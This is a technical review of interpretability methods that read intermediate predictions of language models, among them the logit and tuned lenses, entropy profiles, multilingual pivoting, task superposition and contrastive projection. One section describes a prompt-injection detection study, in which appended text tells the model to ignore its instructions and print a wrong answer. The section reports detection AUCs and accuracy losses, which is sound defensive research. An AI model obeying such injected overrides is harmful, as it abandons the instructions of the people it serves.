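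*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) used the logit lens on GPT-2 to find the layer where the correct answer first ranked top and the layer from which it stayed there. Each prompt contained several documents, one of which held the answer. The gap between the two layers was smaller on average when that document came first or last than when it was in the middle. Kongmanee concludes that the model needs to refine its prediction more in the middle case. But the gap would also grow if the answer had a close competitor, as with Paris and London at layer 3 above, because small changes could then swap the two several times.

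### Entropy-Lens

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 preprint) builds its method on the entropy of the next-token distribution because vocabulary tokens have no natural order. Renumbering the tokens can change the distribution's mean or variance, but not its entropy.

The procedure needs no training. The model generates text, and at each generated token the logit lens gives a distribution for every layer. The entropies of these distributions, in layer order, form that token's entropy profile. Ali and colleagues average the profiles over the generated tokens or join them into one vector.

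They interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as the model adding candidates for the next token (expansion), and a fall as the model removing them (pruning). To check this, they define the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together have 60 per cent of the probability. Changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four Llama and Gemma models. The candidate sets of adjacent layers also overlapped heavily, which suggests that when entropy rises, the model adds to the existing candidates instead of replacing them. The correlation is unsurprising, since both quantities measure how widely a distribution spreads. The evidence also looks thin, because according to the paper's appendix these figures come from a single prompt, a question about whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or odd year.

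Ali and colleagues compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with roughly 100 million to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a blank prompt and averaged the profiles of 32 generated tokens. The profiles grouped by family more than by size. In the GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In the Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. Within a family, the curves of small and large models lined up once the layers were expressed as a fraction of total depth.

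They also trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a profile by finding the most similar ones in its training set. It identified the model family with an F1 score of 98 per cent. However, the test set was a random half of the profiles, so profiles from the same model would normally end up in both halves, and the classifier could do well by recognising the 12 individual models. That would also explain why it scored 96 per cent at identifying a model's size class, although size supposedly has little effect on a profile's shape. A better test would hold out every profile from one model and check whether the classifier still identified its family.

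The low initial entropy in Llama models may reflect the input token rather than candidates for the next token. Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis*, point out that unembedding a token's input vector gives a distribution concentrated mostly on that token. If an early hidden state still resembles the input, the logit lens will show low entropy because it repeats the token the model has just read, as it does at many layers of BLOOM. Entropy will then rise as later layers overwrite the input, which looks like expansion on an entropy profile even if the model has not begun to compare possible continuations. Checking which tokens are in the early candidate sets would show whether this explains the low initial entropy.

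Buonanno and colleagues build on Entropy-Lens to study how uncertainty changes across both layers and token positions, whereas Ali and colleagues mainly use whole entropy profiles to tell models or tasks apart. In a case study of a GPT-type model, Buonanno and colleagues compute the entropy at every layer j and position i of a text, then average each cell of this grid over many texts. The grid separates two effects that a profile averaged over tokens combines. Entropy can fall because a further layer has processed the same context, or because the next position has more context. For example, many continuations are possible after "The capital of", and reading "France" rules out most of them even at the same layer.

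Ali and colleagues also claim that profiles depend on the task. They used 2,400 prompts built from short children's stories, which asked the model to continue the story, count its words or identify its main idea or subject. They shuffled the words in some of the stories to control for simple lexical patterns. A nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished the three tasks with an AUC of 95 to 98 per cent in six instruction-tuned models. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing gives 50 per cent.)

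Scrambling changes the input, but the profiles come from the text the model generates. A word count and a story continuation contain different tokens, which alone could produce different profiles. Ali and colleagues' third experiment makes this more plausible. They asked for a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log on each of 150 topics, and the classifier identified the format with an AUC of about 97 to 99 per cent. The result held for several generalised versions of entropy that give rare tokens more or less weight. So the task results show that profiles differ between tasks, but not that the model uses a different procedure for each kind of task. A fairer comparison would use tasks that all have one-word answers.

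The intermediate layers add information. Ali and colleagues repeated the story experiment on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, this time sampling its text at random. The AUC was 77 per cent with only the last layer's entropies, which require no lens, and 90 per cent with all layers. The profiles also partly separated correct from incorrect answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, with an AUC of 67 to 74 per cent.

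A final experiment on MMLU measured the loss in accuracy from skipping the layers where entropy rose most (expansion layers) or fell most (pruning layers). In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping expansion layers also reduced accuracy more than skipping pruning layers in three of the four Gemma models, but the fourth, an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, showed the reverse.

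### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) also started by removing layers, as part of a broader account of what happens at different depths. They studied 16 models from five families, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters. In eight of them, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, they either deleted one layer at a time, so that the hidden state passed through unchanged, or swapped two adjacent layers. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 predictions without retraining. Middle layers tolerated both changes well, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model and produced very high-entropy predictions.

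The first-layer result suggests another explanation for the collapse of Llama models in Entropy-Lens. Their entropy starts low and rises, so the layer with the largest rise may often be one of the first. Deleting such a layer would ruin the output whether or not it added candidates. Ali and colleagues compared against skipping random layers, but in a 16-layer model a random choice picks the first layer only one time in 16.

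From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages.

| Stage | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention favours nearby tokens; the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that represent meaning | Probes for word sense work best in the middle layers, where entropy is still high |
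| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Entropy and KL divergence to the output fall from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Suppresses unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower token scores become common in the last layers |

The evidence for the first stage has since become more specific. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes assembling words from their pieces as a core process in language models. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this process in Llama2-7B using activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. For English words, they located it at Layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of the word, and the MLP combines this signal with the embedding at the current position. Neither result relies on a prediction trajectory. This matters because the logit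 lens is least reliable in the early layers.

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle of the model, while the logit lens still showed high entropy. They conclude that the features exist by then but do not yet contribute to a confident prediction. (Their text describes the KL divergence to the output as low in the early and middle layers. This is probably a slip, since they then describe it falling from the middle onwards.)

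The evidence for the third and fourth stages comes partly from individual MLP neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives its direct effect on the score of every token. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85 per cent of the model's depth, after which suppression neurons predominate. To test sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating layers at around 80 to 90 per cent of depth improved results on some benchmarks.

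The trajectories in Entropy-Lens only partly fit the four-stage account. The gradual fall in GPT models matches the later stages. The Llama plateau matches a long period of feature building, but the fall starts late instead of near the midpoint, and none of the stages predicts the initial rise. If the low start only reflects repetition of the input, the lens is the source of this last mismatch. Kongmanee's results are compatible with the third stage, since the correct answer usually reached the top rank in the middle or later layers, but they also suggest that the stage boundaries move with the prompt. Lad and colleagues accept that individual tokens may follow different paths, that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages can occur in one layer.

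Belrose and colleagues had earlier found with the tuned lens that perplexity fell with each successive layer, which does not fit well with the idea that the first half of the layers makes little progress towards a prediction. The late start in Lad and colleagues' curves may therefore come partly from representational drift, which the logit lens does not correct. Belrose and colleagues also deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn, and perplexity barely rose unless the deleted layer was the first. Lad and colleagues found that the model was also sensitive to removing the last layers, but they measured the change in its predictions rather than perplexity. Removing a layer that sharpens the distribution could change the output noticeably while barely affecting the average surprisal of the correct token.

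The four stages are a reasonable summary of average behaviour in fairly small transformers, and the evidence is strongest for the first stage. Lad and colleagues seem to have become more cautious. They call the account a framework in the abstract of their June 2025 preprint, but a hypothesis in the version published at NeurIPS, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

### Detecting prompt injection

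A trajectory can be useful even if we can't fully explain its shape. Belrose and colleagues tested whether unusual trajectories reveal prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source contains a command to disregard the model's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, most of them multiple-choice, with a few worked examples in each prompt. In the attack condition, they appended an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

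At each layer they recorded the log-probability that the tuned lens gave to each possible answer, and joined these values into one vector per prompt. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to normal prompts only, so the detectors could not simply learn the attack's wording. The isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours.

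The table gives the AUC for the local outlier factor with each lens. The baseline measures how far a hidden state from the middle layer is from those of normal prompts, without using trajectories.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
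| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The tuned lens trajectory and the single-layer baseline both detected the attack almost perfectly on five tasks. The trajectory did better than the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens did about as well as the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the baseline and the trajectory, because the baseline uses a detailed hidden state from one layer while the trajectory uses a few numbers from every layer.

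They attribute near-perfect detection to tasks where the attack pushes accuracy well below guessing. SST-2 doesn't fit this explanation, because it has two possible answers and accuracy fell only to 49 per cent, about what guessing would give. A detector that used only the final answer probabilities would have shown how much the earlier layers contribute, and a harmless but unexpected sentence at the end of the prompt would have shown whether the method detects attacks or just odd prompts. The experiment also covers only one attack wording and one model that is small by current standards. It gives little reason to prefer trajectories to hidden states for detecting attacks.

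Ali and colleagues have since used related measures to test for wrong answers on MMLU. They also cite a 2024 study by Dombrowski and Corlouer that used similar measures to distinguish truthful from deceptive text when researchers had explicitly told the model which to produce.

### Does each layer refine a guess?

According to the iterative inference hypothesis, a transformer holds a provisional prediction from early on and each layer improves it. Much of the evidence comes from trajectories of intermediate predictions that smoothly approach the model's output. At the last layer, the logit lens is the same as the model's own output step, so its KL divergence from the output must be zero there, regardless of what the earlier layers do. Therefore, only the path to zero can count as evidence for the hypothesis.

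Averaging over prompts can make that path look smoother than it is. Suppose that on each of ten prompts the KL divergence stays at 3 nats until a single layer adds the answer and reduces it to zero. If this happens at layer 11 for the first prompt, layer 12 for the second and so on up to layer 20, the average will fall by 0.3 nats per layer, even though the prediction doesn't improve gradually on any single prompt. Average curves such as those of Lad and colleagues therefore cannot distinguish gradual refinement from sudden changes at different depths, so the hypothesis has to be checked on individual prompts.

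Even on one prompt, drift can make the probability of Paris rise gradually in the logit lens after the model has computed that answer. The tuned lens corrects for drift but can show Paris too early. If the probability of Paris rose at the same layers in both lenses on the same prompt, neither problem alone would be likely to explain the rise.

Belrose and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly, using an argument that Jastrzębski and colleagues developed for image classifiers. Let 𝓛(h) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier to a hidden state h, and let F be what the next layer adds. For a small update,

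𝓛(h + F) ≈ 𝓛(h) + F · ∂𝓛/∂h,

so the layer lowers the loss if F points against the gradient. In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine similarity between the two was negative at least 95 per cent of the time at every layer. Its size never exceeded 0.05, but for random vectors with the same 8.4 million dimensions a value below −0.0006 would occur only 5 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that every layer tends to improve the prediction a little, but it does not show that this is most of what a layer does. A cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25 per cent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest could build features for later layers or move information between positions. The loss here is also computed with the logit lens, so a layer that only moved an existing answer closer to the output's coordinates would count as improving the prediction.

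If later layers refine an early guess, changing that guess should change the output in a similar way. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 160M. At each layer, they took the ten directions that most influenced the lens, replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from another text, and compared the resulting shift in the lens's distribution with the shift in the model's output. The two shifts agreed more closely at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Early readouts therefore predict the output's response less well than late ones, which fits better with a guess that forms along the way than with one present from the start.

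Refinement here means movement towards the model's output, which may be wrong. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to study prompts whose worked examples contained wrong answers. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, using a task that involves judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. Accuracy peaked at an early layer, then fell to chance by the output. Measured by KL divergence, the later layers of such a model still converge on its final prediction, even though the earlier prediction was more accurate.

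## Restricting the prediction to the answers of a task

Accuracy on a multiple-choice task depends on the few tokens that are possible answers, whereas entropy and KL divergence are computed over the whole vocabulary. With an answer distribution, which covers only those tokens, we can follow the choice between the answers from layer to layer.

To build one, a researcher lists the possible answers and, for each answer k, the set S(k) of tokens that express it. If q is the lens's next-token distribution at a layer, the probability of answer k there is

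m(k) = Σ q(v), with v running over S(k).

Adding up m(k) over all the answers gives M, the total probability of the answer set, and the answer distribution is

a(k) = m(k) / M.

Suppose a lens gives Paris 0.02, London 0.01 and everything else 0.97. Then M is 0.03, and rescaling gives Paris 0.67 and London 0.33. The choice looks fairly settled, although the two cities together have only 3 per cent of the probability. If a later layer gives Paris 0.60 and London 0.30, the answer distribution is the same, but M has risen to 0.90. A chart of a(k) alone would not show this change, so it should also show M.

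The two-to-one ratio at the earlier layer may not be noise. Rescaling leaves the logit difference between the cities unchanged at ln 2, or about 0.69. But a lens with a small constant bias towards "Paris" would give the same ratio after "The capital of England is", so it helps to run a prompt with a different correct answer for comparison.

Whole-vocabulary entropy would miss this choice almost completely. It splits into three parts:

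H(q) = H(M) + M · H(a) + (1 − M) · H(rest),

where H(M) is the entropy of the split between the answer set and everything else, and H(rest) is the entropy within everything else. At the earlier layer the middle term is 0.03 × 0.64, or 0.02 nats. If the lens moved all of London's probability to Paris, the entropy profile would fall by only that much.

### Which tokens count as an answer

Leaving an answer out of the set can hide the leading candidate. In the made-up four-layer trajectory above, layer 2 gave Rome 0.90, London 0.06 and Paris 0.04. With only London and Paris in the set, the answer distribution would be 0.60 for London and 0.40 for Paris, and the only sign of Rome would be the low M of 0.10.

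Counting only one way of writing each answer can reverse a ranking. If a lens gives "Canada" 0.25, "America" 0.20 and "USA" 0.18, "Canada" is the top token, but the United States has a higher total, 0.38. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) lists this problem, known as surface-form competition, among the systematic biases in models' output probabilities, along with common-token bias, which favours frequent tokens.

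Many answers take more than one token. The probability of such an answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) estimates these probabilities at intermediate layers with the logit lens. Long answers are at a disadvantage, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each multiply to only 0.60. Using only the first token avoids this, but many other answers may begin with the same token.

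### English in the middle layers of Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues asked in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) whether the Llama-2 models convert other languages into English internally. They followed two versions of one answer, in English and in another language, through the models' layers. Llama-2 is a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7 per cent of its training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent, which is still 2.6 billion tokens.

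Often, one can't tell which language a token belongs to. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts with an obvious next word that belongs to one language. In the translation task, a prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", and stops after the opening quotation mark of the missing translation, 花 ("flower"). The other tasks are to repeat a Chinese word and to fill in a word from its description. Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so one next-token distribution contains the probabilities of both the Chinese word and its translation.

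They applied the logit lens at the last token of each prompt. They avoided the tuned lens because it produces the final Chinese prediction early and could hide the English one. They also did not rescale the two probabilities, so a low total remains visible. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases.

| Layers | Entropy | Leading version of the answer | Token energy |
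|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither has noticeable probability | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

The maximum entropy for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, so the distributions in the first phase are nearly uniform. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows align with one another. The English version also led in the middle layers of the smaller models, and when the target language was German, French or Russian.

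The one exception was repeating Chinese words, where the Chinese version rose together with the English one or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain this. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian words. Languages with more single-token words departed further from the English-first pattern, but four languages are weak evidence for such a trend, especially as they differ in many other ways.

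When a word can be split into tokens in several ways, Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of every token that could begin it. "Flower" has eight such tokens, including "f", "fl" and versions with a leading space, while 花 has two, the character itself and the first of the three bytes that encode it. If the lens's distribution were uniform, rescaling would give English 0.80 and Chinese 0.20. English would seem to dominate the first phase just because it has more tokens, even though all ten tokens together would have a probability of only 0.0003.

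The extra tokens cannot explain the main result, that Chinese overtakes English near the last layer, because the same sets are used at every layer. The extra tokens could still shift the layer at which this happens, and they can produce false matches, because "f" also begins "fire". *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) uses larger sets, with synonyms in 13 languages, and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Such a threshold would also remove real but weak signals.

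### An English pivot or a shared concept space?

The middle phase has two competing explanations. The model may use English as a pivot, translating "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Or it may represent the concept of a flower in a form that isn't specific to any language. Because the training text was mostly English, that form could lie closer to the unembedding vector for "flower" than to the one for 花, and the lens would show the English word even if the model never used it as a step. Wendler and colleagues prefer the second explanation.

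They base this partly on the low token energy in the middle layers, where much of the hidden state points in directions that barely affect the vocabulary scores. This leaves room for information beyond any particular word. But a model that pivoted through English would also need that room to represent the context and the target language, so low token energy is compatible with both explanations.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that multilingual models use an English-centred space. They had four open models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the logit lens readouts. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B. By their count, Aya's training covered 23 languages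 and Gemma's only English. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as prepositions and articles rarely did in Aya and Llama. Words with the same spelling in both languages, like "water" in English and Dutch, cannot be assigned to either, so the paper marks their share separately.

Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that in a language-neutral space all the vectors should work about equally well. Another explanation is that the models represent English text more accurately, which would make the English vectors less noisy.

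In another experiment, they blended the hidden states for one fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch, and accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages. This suggests that the states have a common part for the fact and a separate part for the language. Together, their results fit a shared concept space with an English bias at least as well as word-by-word translation, so they disagree with Wendler and colleagues less than their title suggests.

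*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* hypothesises a third possibility, that large models rely more on separate subspaces for each language than on a shared one. This would help explain why they answer the same question inconsistently in different languages.

The languages in a model's training also seem to matter. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of models' written reasoning. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese. These two had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English and CAT-Thinking to other languages. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive rather than causal. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, it groups tokens by language alone, because the first token of a chain of reasoning has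 no single correct answer. A rise in Japanese tokens therefore shows that the lens's predictions are moving towards Japanese, but not whether the model has found an answer.

The English lead in Llama-2 is well established for simple prompts, and the shared concept space is the more plausible explanation. The lens alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same English words at the same layers.

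### Prompts that fit several tasks

A prompt can also leave open which task the model should perform. After "2 → 4" and then "3 →", the answer could be 6 (doubling), 5 (adding two) or 9 (squaring). A model that is uncertain about the task should mix the answers:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task t, prompt) · p(t | prompt).

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) writes them as

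p(t | prompt) = π(t) p(prompt | t) / Σ π(s) p(prompt | s),

where π(t) is the probability of task t before reading the prompt and the sum runs over all tasks s. Suppose doubling, adding two and squaring have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Since "2 → 4" fits all three equally well, the prediction should be 6, 5 and 9 with those same probabilities. A further example, "5 → 10", would leave only doubling.

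*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares models to two idealised Bayesian predictors. One predictor's prior contains only the tasks seen in training, while the other's covers the wider distribution those tasks came from. Both follow Bayes' rule, but they can assign different probabilities to the same answers because their priors differ.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, studied prompts whose examples come from several tasks, so no single task fits them all. One prompt mixed sums written as numerals with sums written in English, French and Spanish words, with 20 examples of each task in random order, and ended with "91+83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22, a total of 0.98. In each of four such sets of tasks, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave non-negligible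 median probabilities to the answers of at least two tasks.

Xiong and colleagues call this "task superposition" and conclude that a model performs several tasks at once in a single inference call. However, the models clearly gave more probability to the answers of some tasks than others. GPT-3.5 gave a country's capital much more probability than its continent or its capitalised name. When asked for the first or last letter of a word, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter.

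The long answers are weaker evidence for simultaneous computation than they seem. The French answer to 91 + 83 is "cent soixante-quatorze", whose probability is a product over several tokens. Predicting "cent" only requires determining that the sum lies between 100 and 199. The model computes the rest once "cent" is in its input, when the other tasks no longer compete. Also, only "one hundred and seventy-four" counts as the English answer, so the American form without "and" would be counted among the other outputs. A set of tasks with short numerical answers avoids most of these problems. Its tasks are to copy either of two numbers or add them, and all three models gave very little probability to anything but the correct answers.

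### How calibrated are the mixtures?

Xiong and colleagues also claim that larger models match the mix of examples more closely. They tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six tasks, such as negating, doubling or squaring a number, with 60 examples per prompt. One measure is the number of the six correct answers that are among the model's six most probable outputs. The other is the KL divergence between the proportions of the examples, D, and the probabilities of the corresponding answers, P.

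Jacob Drori objects that the KL values show poor calibration even in the best case. He reads the lowest value for a prompt with equal numbers of examples as around 1.5, which is about the KL between two very different distributions. The first three rows below are his examples, rounded. The fourth shows what happens if much of the probability lies outside the answer set and P is not rescaled.

| Probabilities of the six answers | Everything else | KL(D ‖ P) | KL(P ‖ D) |
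|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 three times, 0.004 three times | 0 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 once, 0.02 five times | 0 | 1.49 | 1.31 |
| 0.20 five times, 0.00001 once | 0 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 0.037 six times | 0.78 | 1.51 | −0.33 |

A model could therefore give almost no probability to three tasks, far more to one task than to the others, or equal probability to five and almost none to the sixth, all with nearly the same KL value. Drori uses KL(D ‖ P), but the paper prints the formula as KL(P ‖ D). In that direction, a value of 1.5 would also mean poor calibration, with one task getting roughly 90 per cent of the probability or more, because the maximum with six equally common tasks is ln 6, or 1.79.

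The fourth row is an exception. The model divides its probability perfectly among the tasks but gives the set as a whole only 22 per cent, which alone adds 1.5 to KL(D ‖ P). KL(P ‖ D) is negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence and happens here because the probabilities don't sum to one. The paper doesn't rescale its own example of P either, so the published value could reflect a poor balance between tasks, a low total or both. Reporting M and the answer distribution separately would distinguish these cases.

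Drori's objection undermines the claim about calibration, but not the finding that several tasks can receive substantial probability. For the addition prompt above, the rescaled probabilities of Llama-3 70B have a KL divergence of only about 0.2 nats from equal shares, computed in either direction.

Whether a calibrated model should match the proportions is also debatable. Matching them makes sense if the task is chosen anew for each example. If the model assumes that the whole prompt has one task and a few errors, Bayes' rule favours the majority task much more strongly. Suppose 12 examples follow task A and 8 follow task B, and each example has a 90 per cent chance of following the true task. With equal priors, the odds for A are 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1.

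Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained a single task, such as returning the second character of a string, and then tested it on mixtures of two tasks. With equal numbers of examples, the model gave each answer a probability of about one half, which both assumptions predict. The two assumptions predict different results only for unequal mixtures, and the paper reports that the output followed the proportions there too. This is surprising because the model had been trained only on single-task prompts.

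Drori also challenges a limitation the paper calls "generation collapse", in which the model settles on a single task after generating its first token. He considers a calibrated model that answers one query after another, with each answer added to the examples in the prompt. The long-run share of each task then follows a beta distribution. Starting from ten examples of each of two tasks, the share of either would end up between 0.29 and 0.71 in 95 per cent of runs, so the model would rarely settle on one task. However, the paper may only mean that the model sticks to one task within an answer. A calibrated model would do that too, for example by continuing in French after "cent".

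These measurements all come from the model's output, so they don't show at which layer the mixture forms. In Llama-3 8B, Xiong and colleagues found hidden states on mixed prompts that lay between those for the separate tasks, at layer 14 for copying and adding and at layer 19 for translation. They took these states from the last token before the answer, and the choice of token matters. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) could identify the task from hidden states at many tokens of a prompt in Gemma models. But for most simple tasks, only the state just before the answer reliably made the model perform the task when they moved it into a prompt without examples.

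## Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's

At intermediate layers, the logit lens often shows the same common words whatever the prompt is about. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, "not" and "more" rank near the top after both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Yet Phi-2 continues the first prompt with "too spicy for the child" and the second with "shivering in the snow". To find where the two prompts diverge, *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) subtracts one prompt's hidden states from the other's before applying the unembedding.

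The method runs both prompts, takes the hidden state at the same position after each layer, and computes

s(ℓ) = W (h_A(ℓ) − h_B(ℓ)),

where A and B are the two prompts. Sorting the vocabulary by this score puts the tokens that prompt A favours at the top and those that prompt B favours at the bottom. Nothing needs training.

Researchers already subtract the activations of matched prompts to make vectors for steering a model. Before Tuomi, *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2026) decoded such a difference with the logit lens to study how reasoning models come to write words like "Wait". Tuomi adds rules for choosing the prompts and a systematic way of reading the difference at every layer and position.

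### Why shared content cancels

Matrix multiplication is linear, so W(h_A − h_B) equals W h_A − W h_B. Each token's score is therefore its raw logit on one prompt minus its raw logit on the other. Suppose "not" has a logit of 9.0 on the hot dog prompt and 8.9 on the cold dog prompt, while "delicious" has 5.0 and 2.0. On the hot dog prompt alone, "not" is about 55 times as probable as "delicious". After the subtraction, "delicious" scores 3.0 and "not" scores 0.1.

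The result is a list of score differences, not a next-token distribution. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, the score of token v is ln(p_A(v)/p_B(v)), where p_A and p_B are the distributions that softmax would give for the two sets of raw logits. A token can therefore have the highest score even if it is improbable after both prompts. Du and colleagues apply the final normalisation and softmax to the difference, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. But these numbers still come from a comparison of two prompts, so their entropy would not measure the model's uncertainty about the next token after either prompt.

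Tuomi leaves out the final normalisation. In Phi-2 this reordered only the tokens ranked below the top five. Without the normalisation, the size of the scores can't be compared across layers, because hidden states grow with depth.

### "Hot dog" and "cold dog" by layer

The table shows some of the top tokens on each side of the contrast in Phi-2. Several are fragments, such as "tast", and a dash means Tuomi found nothing legible.

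| Position and side | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", hot side | hot, molten | fried | flavor | vendor, stand |
| "dog", cold side | – | Breed | – | whine, Paw |
| "was", hot side | hot, fiery | boiled | tast | tast, charred |
| "was", cold side | – | – | euth, Paw | grooming, shudder |

The token "dog" is the same in both prompts, so the difference there is zero before the first layer. Any later difference must have come from "hot" or "cold" through attention. At layer 1 the difference is still about temperature, and by layer 5 it is about food. At layer 28 the readout for the hot side at "dog" includes "vendor" and "stand", which often follow "hot dog", so by then the readout mostly reflects the next-word prediction.

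A token can rank first without being closely aligned with the difference, because its score also depends on the length of its row in the unembedding. Tuomi therefore measures what share of the difference's squared length lies along a token's direction. If the difference pointed in a random direction, the best-aligned token would have a share of about 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V)), where d is the number of dimensions and V the size of the vocabulary. For Phi-2 this is 0.89 per cent. At "dog", "fried" ranks first at layer 5 but has a share of only 0.6 per cent, so it is weak evidence on its own. At "was", food tokens stay below 0.7 per cent between layers 10 and 16, but "delicious" reaches 1.9 per cent by layer 24.

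The difference also contains information about more than food. Tuomi built three directions by averaging over many nouns: edibility (foods minus objects), petness (pets minus the same objects) and temperature ("hot" minus "cold" before words like "soup"). At layer 20, the hot dog prompt scored higher than the cold dog prompt on edibility and temperature and lower on petness, all by similar amounts.

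Tuomi then moved the cold dog state towards the hot dog state along one direction at a time, and measured food words' share of the total probability of food and animal words. At layer 20, changing edibility alone raised this share from zero to 0.03, changing petness alone raised it to 0.01, and changing both raised it to 0.98. Changing temperature had no effect, although temperature is a large part of the difference between the two states. The jump to 0.98 can occur without any special interaction between edibility and petness, because the share changes slowly near zero and quickly around one half. Two changes that have little effect separately can therefore have a large effect together.

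### Matching the prompts

A readout reflects every difference between the two prompts, including those the researcher did not intend. Tuomi gives three rules for keeping the unintended ones out and tests each on an example in Phi-2.

The prompts should begin with the same few words, because a difference in the first token has an outsized effect. At layer 8, the first token's hidden state is about twenty times as long as the others. Pairing "The hot dog was" with "the cold dog was", with a small "t", moved the best food token at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12, counting from zero. When both prompts opened with "My grandmother said that", a food token ranked first. The direction found with that opening had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction from the short prompts when their capitals matched, and 0.64 when they didn't. By layer 24 all three versions showed food clearly, so the mismatch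 mainly affects the middle layers.

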